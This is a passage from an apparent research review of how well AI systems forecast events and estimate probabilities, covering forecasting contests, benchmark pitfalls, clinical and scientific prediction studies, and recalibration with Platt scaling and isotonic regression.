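The Metaculus Cup ranks people and bots individually in one open contest. On 20 August the bot laertes led the summer Cup with 661 points, ahead of a human entrant with 621 (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). AI systems held the top two places when the Cup ended in September. No AI had won it before, according to AFP (*Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). Entrants earn points on each question, so the ranking also rewards answering many questions, which takes a bot very little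 effort.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. It issues 500 questions every two weeks. Half are taken from prediction platforms, for example whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030, and a program generates the other half from data series such as inflation expectations. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that a system from Cassi AI had overtaken the superforecasters on the questions from prediction platforms. Several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall.

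| Contest | AI side | Human side | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureEval, summer 2026 | Ten best bots, combined | Ten professionals, combined | Professionals ahead by 0.26 points, within chance |
| Metaculus Cup, September 2026 | Individual bots | Individual entrants | Bots first and second |
| ForecastBench market questions, August 2026 | Systems with search and other aids | Median superforecaster forecast, from 2024 | Cassi 76.6, superforecasters 75.6 |

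The ForecastBench scores are on an index where always answering 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. The one-point difference is weaker evidence than the Metaculus results, because the superforecasters last answered in July 2024 and never answered the questions given to Cassi. An adjustment for difficulty links the two sets of questions. On market questions, it compares each forecaster's Brier score with the market price's. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, found that the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and measured advantage over the market had not changed. The newer questions in the pool were harder, which shifted the whole scale, so index values from different dates are not comparable.

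Single models do worse than these systems. In the spring FutureEval, the best bot using a single model with Metaculus's standard prompt and a news search placed 18th out of 173. A year earlier, a bot of that kind placed second out of 96. Metaculus's *FutureEval* estimates that good surrounding software is worth about nine months of progress in the models, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general models are about six months behind specialised systems.

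Metaculus ran eight models in these tournaments at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and all eight scored higher with more reasoning. GPT-5.1's average score rose from 4.6 to 11.3. Sarfati and colleagues found that reasoning added only 1.9 percentage points of accuracy, but their forecaster was a much smaller model and may have had less to gain.

### Forecasts from the question alone

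Systems entered in forecasting contests usually use news reports, but *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models given only the wording of each question. The study sampled 3,000 yes/no questions in nine fields from more than 600,000 that the prediction market Polymarket had already settled. The table covers the roughly half that settled after June 2025. It compares the models with a constant forecast equal to the share of these questions that resolved "yes". This is a slightly demanding standard, because no forecaster could have known that share exactly in advance.

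| Forecaster | Brier score | Gain over the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate for every question | 0.216 | |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.030 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.028 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.024 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.006 (within chance) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | −0.018 |

The Claude models' error was 11% to 15% lower than the base rate's. Most of their remaining error came from not knowing which events would happen, rather than from poor calibration. For Opus on these questions, Murphy's decomposition gives a reliability penalty of 0.012 and a resolution of 0.034, against an uncertainty of 0.215. Perfect calibration would lower its Brier score only from 0.193 to 0.181. On the older questions, some of which its training data could have covered, Opus had better resolution (0.048) but worse calibration (a reliability penalty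 of 0.023).

Newer Claude versions did no better than older ones. The two Sonnets were indistinguishable, even though Sonnet 4.6 had the advantage that 480 of its supposedly new questions had settled before its training data ended. Opus 4.6 was worse than Opus 4.1 by 0.009, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.017. But each comparison spans only a few months of development, and none of these models is current. The trend is clearer over longer periods. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, estimated in 2025 that models without access to search or market prices were improving by 0.036 Brier points a year on ForecastBench's market questions.

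Scores also varied by field, much more than they did between Claude versions. The four Claude models scored between 0.123 and 0.166 on weather and between 0.195 and 0.208 on sports. Li and colleagues conclude that the field matters more than the model, but the fields may have had different base rates, so raw Brier scores can't establish that the models are better at forecasting weather. In geopolitics, the two Opus versions scored 0.102 and 0.229 on the same 34 questions. Base rates can't explain that gap, but the sample is small.

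The models also tended to make large errors on the same questions. The correlation of squared errors between pairs of Claude models was 0.53 on the older questions and 0.75 on the newer ones. Averaging the forecasts of several Claude models would therefore cancel few of their errors about new events.

### What each part of a forecasting system adds

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater and measures its parts separately. Ten copies of a model research the question independently. Each searches for information, uses the results to choose further searches, and then estimates a probability. A supervisor model compares the ten explanations and runs more searches on points of disagreement, such as the correct base rate. If the supervisor is highly confident in a revised probability, the system uses that; otherwise, it uses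 the average of the ten. Finally, a fixed formula called Platt scaling moves the result away from 50%, for example from 70% to 81%.

The table gives Brier scores on 498 ForecastBench questions. Alur and colleagues measured the steps in separate experiments, so the gains don't add up to a total.

| Step | Without it | With it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the news | 0.1230 | 0.1140 | 0.0090 |
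| Averaging ten forecasts instead of using one | 0.1182 | 0.1140 | 0.0042 |
| Supervisor with further searches | 0.1140 | 0.1125 | 0.0015 |
| Platt scaling of the average | 0.1140 | 0.1076 | 0.0064 |

Search gave the largest gain, but only when the model could follow up on what it found. With one search provider, a model limited to three queries written in advance scored 0.1217, barely better than without search. This may explain why search showed no benefit in earlier studies. The choice of provider affected results in these experiments, but when Metaculus tried eleven search setups with one model, none was clearly best.

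The gain from averaging follows from the algebra of squared error. For $k$ forecasts $p_j$ with average $\bar p$, and a result $y$,

$$(\bar p-y)^2=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}(p_j-y)^2-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}(p_j-\bar p)^2.$$

If two runs give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to an event that happens, their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The average forecast, 0.7, has a squared error of 0.09. The difference of 0.04 is the variance of the two forecasts. The squared error of an average forecast is therefore never higher than the mean squared error of the individual forecasts, and averaging helps most when they disagree most. A gain of 0.0042 suggests that single runs were typically six or seven percentage points from the average. Asking a model to pick the best of the ten forecasts gave a score of 0.1191, worse than averaging.

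The supervisor's contribution is doubtful. Its gain of 0.0015 is no larger than the difference between two measurements of the same forecast, 0.1182 in one experiment and 0.1199 in another. Alur and colleagues also report 0.1076 for both the scaled average and the complete system, so the supervisor may add nothing to the scaled average.

Platt scaling can't improve discrimination, so its gain of 0.0064 means the probabilities had been too close to 50%. Alur and colleagues attribute this hedging to the models' training, but averaging can also cause it, since an average is less extreme than the most confident forecasts in it. The small forecaster that Sarfati and colleagues tested was overconfident, so the same correction would have made its forecasts worse.

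The complete system scored 0.1076, which was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' 0.1110. On a harder set of 1,610 questions, drawn from 322 actively traded markets at five dates each, the system scored 0.1258 and the market price scored 0.1106. An average of the two with two thirds of the weight on the price scored 0.106, so the system's forecasts seem to have contained some information that the price lacked.

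### Prompts that begin from base rates

Changing the prompt takes much less work than building such a system. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 38 prompts on four models of the time, including GPT-4o. Some prompts included an instruction to begin from the base rate. Another approach is to have the model imagine 100 similar cases and count how many would end in "yes", which is a more concrete way to estimate a base rate. Most prompts made a negligible difference. Mentioning base rates helped slightly, but encouraging Bayesian reasoning made forecasts clearly worse.

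Encouraging Bayesian reasoning may make forecasts worse because a forecaster has to invent the likelihoods, which the models in Filbry and colleagues' protein task did not have to do. Multiplying several invented likelihood ratios can move an estimate far from a sensible starting point.

Base-rate prompts may help only slightly because a capable model already considers how often such things happen. If so, giving it the actual base rate should help more than telling it to think of one. Asking for "100 similar cases" doesn't give the model any data, but the funding office has real cases it could provide.

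In its standard prompt, Metaculus asks the model for the time remaining, the outcome if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer, and reminds it that the world usually changes slowly. That is reasonable advice on a platform where about 70% of yes/no questions resolve "no". But Alur and colleagues found that changing the prompt did little to reduce hedging, and that applying a formula to the model's forecasts afterwards worked better.

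### Leaks, hindsight and borrowed prices

A forecasting test is valid only if the forecaster has no information from after the forecast date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains how easily a test on past events can fail to meet this condition.

Outcomes can leak into a forecasting test through the model's training data or through search. Alur and colleagues give the example of a model that must predict, as if in July 2024, whether Alphabet's share price will reach $190 by December. It searches for "Google stock price analysis" and may find a page that mentions the later price. A date filter doesn't reliably prevent this, because publishers update old pages. Alur and colleagues had another model flag suspicious search results and estimated that 1.65% of all results contained a leak. Removing every flagged response changed the Brier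 score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. This check is reassuring but incomplete, because the flagging model missed 9 of the 25 leaks in a sample that people reviewed.

The choice of questions can also introduce hindsight. Suppose a platform asked a thousand questions in 2025 of the form "Will this happen before 2030?", and twenty of the events have happened by now. A researcher who collects only settled questions gets those twenty, all with the answer "yes". On that sample, a forecaster who says 90% to everything scores far better than a calibrated one who gave each event 10%. Both the Polymarket sample and the 322 Bridgewater markets consist of questions that had already settled, so they may contain too many early "yes" results. Comparing a model with the market price on the same questions reduces the problem, because the price was also set before the outcomes were known.

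The third error is to credit a model for accuracy that comes from market prices. These prices are excellent forecasts. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes a study of about a million questions on four platforms, in which events with a forecast of $p$% happened about $p$% of the time, though the study also found consistent errors in some important areas. ForecastBench gives tournament entrants the market price in the prompt. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

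Dominus measured how much supplying the price improves forecasts. ForecastBench's own simple models scored 68.1 on the index with the price and 51.5 without it, while always answering 50% scores 50. Submitting the supplied price unchanged would have scored 70.9, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better. Cassi and the superforecasters scored higher, at 76.6 and 75.6. In a stricter test against the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days more recent, 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse and none did demonstrably better after correction for the number of comparisons.

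Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that an AI that follows market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, even when the market is overreacting to news. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasts, but the objection is fair. Following a good price is sensible for a user who only wants the best estimate. But the funding office has no market for its eleventh project, so a score that depends on market prices is of little use to it.

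The table shows how far each result avoids the three errors.

| Result | Leaked outcomes | Choice of questions by hindsight | Borrowed forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureEval | Avoided | Avoided, since questions settle within the season | Professionals' forecasts hidden, but bots may find prices elsewhere |
| Metaculus Cup | Avoided | Largely avoided | Possible, from the crowd or from markets |
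| ForecastBench, market questions | Avoided | Possible, while slower questions remain open | Price supplied |
| ForecastBench, data-series questions | Avoided | Largely avoided | No market price to copy |
| Polymarket analysis | Possible for Sonnet 4.6 | Possible | Avoided |
| AIA Forecaster, past questions | Rare | Possible | Price supplied in some tests |
| AIA Forecaster, live questions | Avoided | Possible, since only early closers count | Market sites blocked |

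FutureEval comes closest to a clean comparison between models and skilled people. The live test of the AIA Forecaster is the best evidence of what a system can do without market prices, but it is small. On 64 markets that closed by 26 August 2025, the system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, where lower is better. The score without search is much worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The market price scored 0.111, but 64 questions are too few to show whether the system with search was more accurate.

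Even a clean result applies only to questions like those in the test. The funding office may want a conditional forecast, such as how likely the project is to succeed if it receives half its budget. Alexander reports that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago, and that a new test is under way. Good forecasters, human and AI, have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it solved one. One such surprise is weak evidence of miscalibration, but Alexander describes misses in the same direction every year, which suggests a calibration error that good average scores on other subjects would not reveal.

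## Accuracy and calibration on individual cases and experiments

Many judgments concern results that already exist, such as which of a hospital's patients died last year or how a laboratory's last experiment turned out. A tester can hide such a result, ask a model how likely it was and score the answer at once, whereas a forecast can't be scored until the outcome is known. A funding office could do the same with its closed files. However, it is harder than with forecasts to guarantee that the model has never seen the answer, because published records and papers end up in training data.

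### Risk scores for people

In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) gave 17 models ten facts about each of 160,000 people from a US census survey and asked whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. People with the same age, job and schooling can earn more or less than that, so even a perfect judge would have to give many people a probability well away from 0 and 1.

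The models ranked people well, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated. GPT-4o mini's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.85 and an ECE of 0.24. When it wrote the probability as a number, its ECE fell to 0.05 and its AUROC only to 0.83. XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method for tabular data, had an AUROC of 0.90 and an ECE of nearly zero after training on data from 1.5 million people. Most of the instruction-tuned models were better calibrated when they wrote the probability, although Lin and colleagues had found no consistent advantage to written numbers in early experiments.

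That training distorted the token probabilities. Llama 3 70B had an AUROC of 0.86 both before and after the training, but the model went from 7 points underconfident to 22 points overconfident. An average over everybody can also hide errors for particular groups. Among people with the same true chance of a high income, Mixtral 8x22B scored Black people an average of 17 points lower than Asian people. Most of the other models had much smaller gaps, and some were biased in the opposite direction.

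These models are old, but later work found the same combination of useful ranking and poor calibration on many more subjects. Ren and colleagues, whose median figures for GPT-4o mini appeared earlier, also found that on many tasks, scores near 0 or 1 gave the right verdict more often than scores near the middle, even when the scores were poorly calibrated overall. The AUROC for using a score's distance from the middle to tell right verdicts from wrong ones ranged from about 0.4 to 0.9 and was highest on the tasks where the model already ranked people well. An office could therefore act on a judge's most extreme scores and have staff read the files with scores near the middle, but only after checking that the judge ranks its projects well.

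Newer language models have improved but still do worse than trained programs. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026) tested five language models without examples on 32 datasets, eight of them published after the models' training data ended. All but the smallest did about as well as TabPFN-3 Plus, a specialised model for tables, given 16 labelled examples. That is useful to an organisation with no labelled examples, but most organisations with an archive have more than 16. *VRLLM* (2026) tested several generations of frontier models on 10,000 of a company's transactions. Ranking improved with each generation, and the models that ranked transactions best also came closer to the true base rate. But none of them caught any positive cases at the false-alarm rate the company's system allows.

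### Good ranking, wrong risk

*CURA* (2026) points out that most studies of language models and clinical risk report how well the model ranks patients but pay little attention to calibration. Lee and colleagues measured both ranking and calibration for MedJev, the open model for medical records described earlier. They used records from a single US hospital and gave the model only information available to staff at the time of the prediction, which for deaths in hospital was 24 hours after admission. The table compares MedJev, which had no labelled examples, with XGBoost trained on up to 1,000 of the hospital's own cases.

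| Outcome | How often it occurred | MedJev AUROC | MedJev ECE | XGBoost AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 2.6% | 0.926 | 0.29 | 0.902 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 20.5% | 0.671 | 0.27 | 0.684 |
| Stay longer than 7 days | 22.9% | 0.688 | 0.19 | 0.719 |
| Admission, predicted on arrival at the emergency department | 37.9% | 0.745 | 0.15 | 0.809 |
| Admission, predicted two hours after arrival | 44.9% | 0.742 | 0.08 | 0.824 |

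MedJev's ranking of patients by risk of death is excellent, but its probabilities are unusable as they stand. They averaged 31.2%, while 2.6% of the patients died. The expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.286 equals the difference between those two averages, so no group of predictions had an average below its actual death rate. The Brier score must have been at least $0.286^2\approx0.082$, because a mean squared error is never smaller than the square of the mean error. Predicting 2.6% for every patient would have given a better score of 0.025.

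A model can make this mistake because ranking and calibration need different information. Suppose that a certain set of test results is ten times as common among patients who die as among those who survive. Bayes' rule combines that ratio with the base rate:

$$\frac{0.026}{0.974}\times10\approx0.27\;\Rightarrow\;21\%\qquad\qquad\frac{0.30}{0.70}\times10\approx4.3\;\Rightarrow\;81\%$$

A judge that assumes a death rate of 30% instead of 2.6% multiplies every patient's odds of dying by 16, which leaves their ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. A model can learn from medical texts which signs are dangerous, but the share of patients who die depends on whom the hospital admits and when the prediction is made, and a single patient's record includes neither.

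The other rows of the table fit the explanation that MedJev starts too close to even odds, because its ECE rises as outcomes get rarer. Jev also gave rare labels too high a probability. Five outcomes at one hospital can't establish a general rule, though, and a small Qwen model had an ECE of only 0.02 for deaths. Qwen's average probability was more accurate than MedJev's, but its AUROC was just 0.711, so it was much worse at identifying the patients in danger. A simple formula fitted to some known local outcomes corrects most of MedJev's error without changing how it ranks patients.

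MedJev needed no such correction on exam questions. It answered between 72.5% and 80.1% of questions correctly on three multiple-choice sets, with an ECE of 0.028 to 0.063. Each question has exactly one right option, so the model's confidence only has to match how often it picks that option, and no hospital's death rate is involved. Some of these questions have been public since 2020 and may have been in the model's training data. Good calibration on medical exams is therefore not evidence that a model can estimate a patient's risk.

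The weaker results on admissions have a different cause, since MedJev also ranked those patients less well. Lee and colleagues suggest that death depends mainly on how ill a patient is, while admission also depends on the hospital's policies, free beds and habits. XGBoost needed only about 100 to 200 local cases to match MedJev on admissions, but it hadn't caught up on deaths after 1,000. Similarly, general knowledge might help the funding office's judge predict whether a water pump will work, but not whether the office's own reviewers will call the project a success.

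The result for deaths is less impressive than it looks, for two reasons. First, a random sample of 1,000 admissions would include only about 22 deaths, so XGBoost had little to learn from, although the archive held more than 265,000 admissions available for training. Second, MedJev's additional training used clinical notes from the same hospital. If those included notes about the test patients, MedJev may have been trained on the outcomes it was asked to predict. That can't explain most of its skill, because the general model it was built on had an AUROC of 0.899 without the notes.

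Results on other medical records are less favourable. *TRIAGE* (2026) tested models on patient measurements taken at irregular intervals and scored them by the area under the precision-recall curve, which rewards finding rare cases without raising many false alarms. GPT-5.1 scored 7 points lower than a specialised model on one dataset and 47 points lower on another. The open model gpt-oss-120b had a mean expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.239.

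### Judging hypotheses from earlier results

Experiments raise the same problem of the starting rate. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test built from three large collections of biological data. The judge gives the probability that a hypothesis is true, typically that a drug reduces the activity of a gene in one line of cancer cells. The prompt contains up to 16 results on related drugs, genes and cells, but never the result of the direct test of the hypothesis, which provides the correct answer.

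Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.752 and 0.737, but neither had a significantly better Brier score than a judge that always answers 50%. Their probabilities were below 50% on average, which is too low because exactly half of the hypotheses in the test are true.

The researchers chose the 50% base rate, balancing the test because the original data were not balanced. A model that has learned that most drugs do not affect most genes will give low probabilities, which the test counts as errors even if they would be right in a laboratory. Telling the models to start from 50% modestly improved their calibration but worsened their ranking. Part of the measured miscalibration may therefore come from the test's artificial base rate. The models also contributed to it by changing their probabilities more after each new result than the outcomes justified.

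### Predicting the result of an experiment

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict the results of experiments. Specialists wrote 405 questions based on physics, chemistry and biology papers published after March 2025, when the tested models' training data had already ended. Each question describes an experiment's set-up and measurements, then asks what happened. Fifteen models answered without web search, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. A separate group of experts, three quarters of them with doctorates, answered questions in their own subfields.

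The models answered 14% to 26% of the questions correctly, and the experts about 20%. Guessing explains a good part of both figures, because about 40% of the questions are multiple choice with three or four options. If each of those has one right option, guessing on them alone would give an overall score of 10% to 13%. Background facts chosen by experts raised the models' accuracy by about 3 percentage points, but background that the models wrote for themselves usually lowered it.

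Models and experts differed far more in how well they recognised which of their answers were correct. Both rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict the result without doing the experiment. The experts were correct about 5% of the time at the lowest rating and 80% at the highest. The models were correct about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave, and their stated confidence did not indicate accuracy either. A laboratory could therefore have used the experts' ratings, but not the models', to choose which predictions to act on.

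The experts' advantage applies to few questions. If they were right at least 5% of the time at every rating and 20% overall, they can have given the top rating to at most about a fifth of the questions. But their ratings reflected a real difference between questions, because the models also did better on those the experts called feasible. The questions apparently contained clues to their difficulty that the models' own ratings did not reflect.

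### How much will a change help?

Machine-learning experiments are cheap to run, so researchers can collect many results that no model was trained on. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had three models propose changes to working programs for eight prediction contests, such as identifying dog breeds from photographs. Half of the 288 ideas were meant to improve the program's score and half to worsen it while still looking sensible. The researchers tested each idea once, and 269 gave usable results. Five judges received the program, its current score, the idea and the new code, and predicted the new score.

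Bansal and colleagues divided each change by the standard deviation ($\sigma$) of all the changes in that contest to make contests comparable. They then fitted a straight line to the predicted changes as a function of the actual changes. $R^2$ is the share of variation that the line explains, and a slope of 1 means that predicted changes grow as fast as actual ones. The fourth column is calculated from the second and third.

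| Judge | $R^2$ | Slope of prediction on result | Slope of result on prediction | Direction right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 69% |

All five judges predicted the direction of a change better than guessing would. About 43% of the ideas raised the score, so always predicting a decline would have been right at most 57% of the time. More reasoning helped the three strongest judges, raising Opus 5.5's $R^2$ from 0.35 to 0.49. If results follow a bell curve, an $R^2$ of 0.49 means that picking the idea Opus 5.5 ranks highest gains on average $\sqrt{0.49}=70\%$ of what the best idea would have gained. None of the three models that wrote ideas favoured its own.

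Bansal and colleagues conclude from the slopes below 1 that every model underestimates the size of changes. This is true when ideas are selected by their actual results. For an idea that raised the score by $2\sigma$, the best judge predicted a gain of only about $1.2\sigma$. But any forecaster with incomplete information looks too cautious on this test, because it can't foresee all of the largest changes. Random variation between training runs lowers the slope further.

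Somebody choosing which idea to run sees the prediction before the result, so the relevant test is to regress the result on the prediction. The slopes of this regression and the reverse one multiply to $R^2$. For Opus 5.5, $R^2$ is $0.49$ and the reverse slope is $0.61$, so this slope is $0.49/0.61\approx0.80$. When Opus 5.5's prediction was $1\sigma$ higher, the result was on average only $0.8\sigma$ higher. For Kimi K3, it was $0.6\sigma$ higher. By this measure, which matches the definition of calibration, the judges' predicted changes were too large.

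### Choosing the better of two ideas

A research group often only needs to know which of two ideas is better. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, collected 11,488 pairs of methods from public leaderboards, mostly for language tasks. They removed results, names and dates from the descriptions, trained small models on most of the pairs and tested them on 869 others. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and was marked correct only if it picked the better method both times.

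| Judge | Language tasks | Other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 20.1% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to name the winner | 77.1% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, best trained version on other fields | 71.4% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 61.1% | 46.0% |

A judge that tosses a coin each time scores 25% under this rule, and one that always picks the first idea scores 0%, which is how the untrained model could do worse than chance. But a judge that guesses once and keeps its guess when the order changes scores 50%, so the scores of 46% to 49% in other fields, such as speech synthesis and molecular chemistry, are weak evidence of any skill. The results on language tasks are much stronger, and one trained version also scored 67.5% on a test set that another group built.

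Training partly taught the models to favor newer methods. In the training pairs, the newer method won more than three times as often as the older one. The model trained to pick the winner got 84.9% of test pairs right when the newer method was better and 69.7% when the older one was. One of the versions trained to explain its choices sometimes justified its choice by calling an idea more recent, although the descriptions had no dates. Favoring the newer method works fairly well on a leaderboard, but it can't help a funding office choose between two proposals from the same month. The models also pick a winner without giving a probability, so the office would not learn which choices were close.

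### Estimating statistics that nobody has published

Many of the numbers people want from a judge are averages or rates, and a model may remember the well-known ones. Renda, Ross and Andreas, in *OPENESTIMATE*, avoided this by computing 178 statistics from data on US health, company finance and salaries, most for randomly chosen combinations of conditions. One example is the average weight of adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above a certain level. The model answers with a probability distribution, which shows both its best estimate and how sure it is.

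Across six models, none of them current, the estimates were about as accurate as those from a random sample of five people, companies or jobs from the same data. The table shows how often o4-mini's estimate was closer to the truth than one from a small random sample.

| Data | Against 5 samples | Against 30 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 74% | 38% |
| Company finance | 51% | 51% |
| Salaries | 37% | 9% |

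The result for company finance is probably due more to the samples than to the model. A few companies raise enormous sums, so even thirty companies give a poor idea of the average. The estimates were more useful when combined with data. When Renda and colleagues used o4-mini's distribution as the starting point and updated it with five samples, the result beat the samples alone about 70% of the time in all three areas.

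All the models tended to estimate too high. Confidence was a good guide to accuracy for the health statistics, but not reliably for the other two subjects. Changing the prompt, the temperature or the amount of reasoning made little difference.

### Does success on one task carry over?

A model that judges one question well may do badly on similar ones. Ren and colleagues had models predict the main outcome in each dataset and up to ten of its other columns. For GPT-4o mini, only 19% of the variation in AUROC was between datasets, and the other 81% was between columns of the same dataset, some of which the model predicted almost perfectly and others no better than chance. A model's average success on the other columns was also a poor guide to its success on the main outcome.

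Part of this variation arises because some columns are hard for anybody to predict. When Ren and colleagues divided each AUROC by that of a trained XGBoost model, the share of variation between datasets rose to 53%. Models seem to be better at some subjects than at others, but the raw AUROC is what matters to a user who needs to know whether the predictions are good enough.

Results also varied by task in the other studies. In the machine-learning contests, GPT-6 Astra's $R^2$ was 0.81 on one task and 0.02 on another. Cruz and colleagues found at least one well-calibrated model for each of their five census questions, but the model varied by question.

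Calibration carried over to new data in one study but not in another. Igoe and colleagues trained a model on two of their biological collections and tested it on the third, where it stayed calibrated but lost much of its ability to rank hypotheses. After Lee and colleagues adjusted MedJev's confidence on one set of exam questions, its ECE on a set of difficult diagnoses rose from 0.071 to 0.112. The base rate may explain the difference. All three biological collections were half true and half false, so a confidence scale learned on two of them suited the third. MedJev was right on about 73% of the exam questions but only 56% of the diagnoses, so the same scale could not suit both.

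Validation therefore has to use the same question, population and stage as the intended use. If the funding office wants to know whether projects will meet their goals, it should test the judge on that outcome, using only what each file contained on the day of the decision. Good results at predicting whether projects will finish on time are not a substitute, even with the same files.

Even without known results, the office can screen out questions a model is unlikely to judge well by checking how widely its scores vary. In Ren and colleagues' data, a model that gave nearly everyone the same score usually ranked them badly. GPT-4o mini's AUROC averaged 0.72 over all datasets but 0.84 on those where its scores had a standard deviation of at least 0.4. There were clear exceptions, so a wide spread justifies further testing but not trust. Asking the smaller models to predict their own performance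 did not help.

The number of cases to collect depends on what the office wants to check. Suppose it draws fifty past projects at random, of which five succeeded, and the judge's probabilities average 30%. The observed success rate of 10% has a standard error of about 4 points, so the office can be confident that the judge is too optimistic. But an AUROC of 0.75 from five successes and 45 failures has a standard error of about 0.13, so it is barely distinguishable from the 0.5 expected from guessing. To test the ranking, the office can add all the remaining successes in its archive, because AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of successes. It should leave these extra cases out of the calibration check, because calibration does depend on that proportion.

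## Correcting the model's probabilities with known outcomes

A judge that ranks projects well but gives probabilities that are too high is still useful, because known results can correct the numbers. In *recalibration*, the funding office runs the judge on finished projects, pairs each probability with the project's result, fits a formula to those pairs, and applies it to the judge's probabilities for new projects. CalibFormer gets its labelled cases from the prompt, but the methods here need cases that are not in the prompt, because otherwise the prompt would give the judge their results. The office also has to set aside other finished projects to test the corrected probabilities, since a formula tends to look good on the cases it was fitted to.

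### Three formulas

*Platt scaling* works on log-odds, $\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. It multiplies the log-odds by a slope $a$ and adds an intercept $b$:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p')=a\,\operatorname{logit}(p)+b$$

A program chooses the $a$ and $b$ that give the best logarithmic score on the labelled cases. Suppose it finds a slope of 0.6 and an intercept of −0.5. A stated 90% has log-odds of $\ln 9\approx2.197$, so the corrected log-odds are $0.6\times2.197-0.5\approx0.818$, and the corrected probability is $1/(1+e^{-0.818})\approx69\%$. The same formula turns 70% into 50%, 50% into 38% and 10% into 14%. The slope pulls every probability towards 50%, and the intercept then lowers them all. A stated 10% still rises because the slope raises it by more than the intercept lowers it.

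*Temperature scaling* fits the temperature $T$ described earlier, which gives a slope of $1/T$ and no intercept. It can correct a judge that is too confident in both directions, but not one whose probabilities are all too high, because it leaves 50% unchanged. The earlier correction for unrepresentative reference cases has a slope of 1 and an intercept set by the two base rates, so it can shift all the probabilities up or down but cannot correct overconfidence in both directions. The AIA Forecaster's formula, which moved 70% to 81%, has a slope of about 1.7 and no intercept.

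*Isotonic regression* assumes only that the corrected probability never falls as the stated one rises. Suppose the judge assigns probabilities of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% to four groups of ten projects, and 1, 4, 3 and 7 projects succeed in the respective groups. The success rate falls from 40% to 30% between the second and third groups, so the method merges them and gives both their joint rate of 35%. The corrected probabilities are 10%, 35%, 35% and 70%. Assuming so little helps when the judge's errors follow no simple curve, but with few labelled cases the corrections mostly reflect chance variation in the outcomes.

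None of these formulas can make the judge better at telling good projects from bad ones. If $g$ is strictly increasing, then $g(p_i)>g(p_j)$ exactly when $p_i>p_j$. AUROC depends only on such comparisons, so $g$ doesn't change it. Platt scaling preserves the order whenever its slope is positive, but isotonic regression can create ties, as it did for the 40% and 60% projects.

Platt scaling therefore does not change which projects an office funds if it picks the ten highest-ranked. It may change the selection if the office funds every project above 50%, because the formula above lowers a project's probability from 65% to 47%.

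### How many labelled cases it takes

Platt scaling estimates only two numbers, so it can work with far fewer cases than training a new model would need. Lee and colleagues used it on MedJev, whose estimates of patients' risk of death were far too high. The correction reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.286 to 0.007 for deaths, from 0.272 to 0.024 for readmissions, and from 0.191 to 0.027 for long stays.

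With 50 labelled admissions, the ECE for deaths was about 0.03. With 200 cases, the ECE ranged from 0.014 to 0.064 across the yes/no outcomes, so the ECE of 0.007 probably required more than 200 cases.

Predicting zero risk of death for every patient would give an ECE of 0.026, because 2.6% of the patients died, so an ECE of 0.03 does not show that a model's estimates are good. When an outcome is rare, the number of labelled cases with that outcome matters more than the total number of labelled cases. A random sample of 50 admissions contains about one death on average, and more than a quarter of such samples contain none. A Platt formula fitted to a sample without deaths would push every patient's estimated risk towards zero. Even 200 admissions contain only about five deaths, which leaves the overall death rate uncertain by a factor of two or more in either direction.

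### Using the formula in another field

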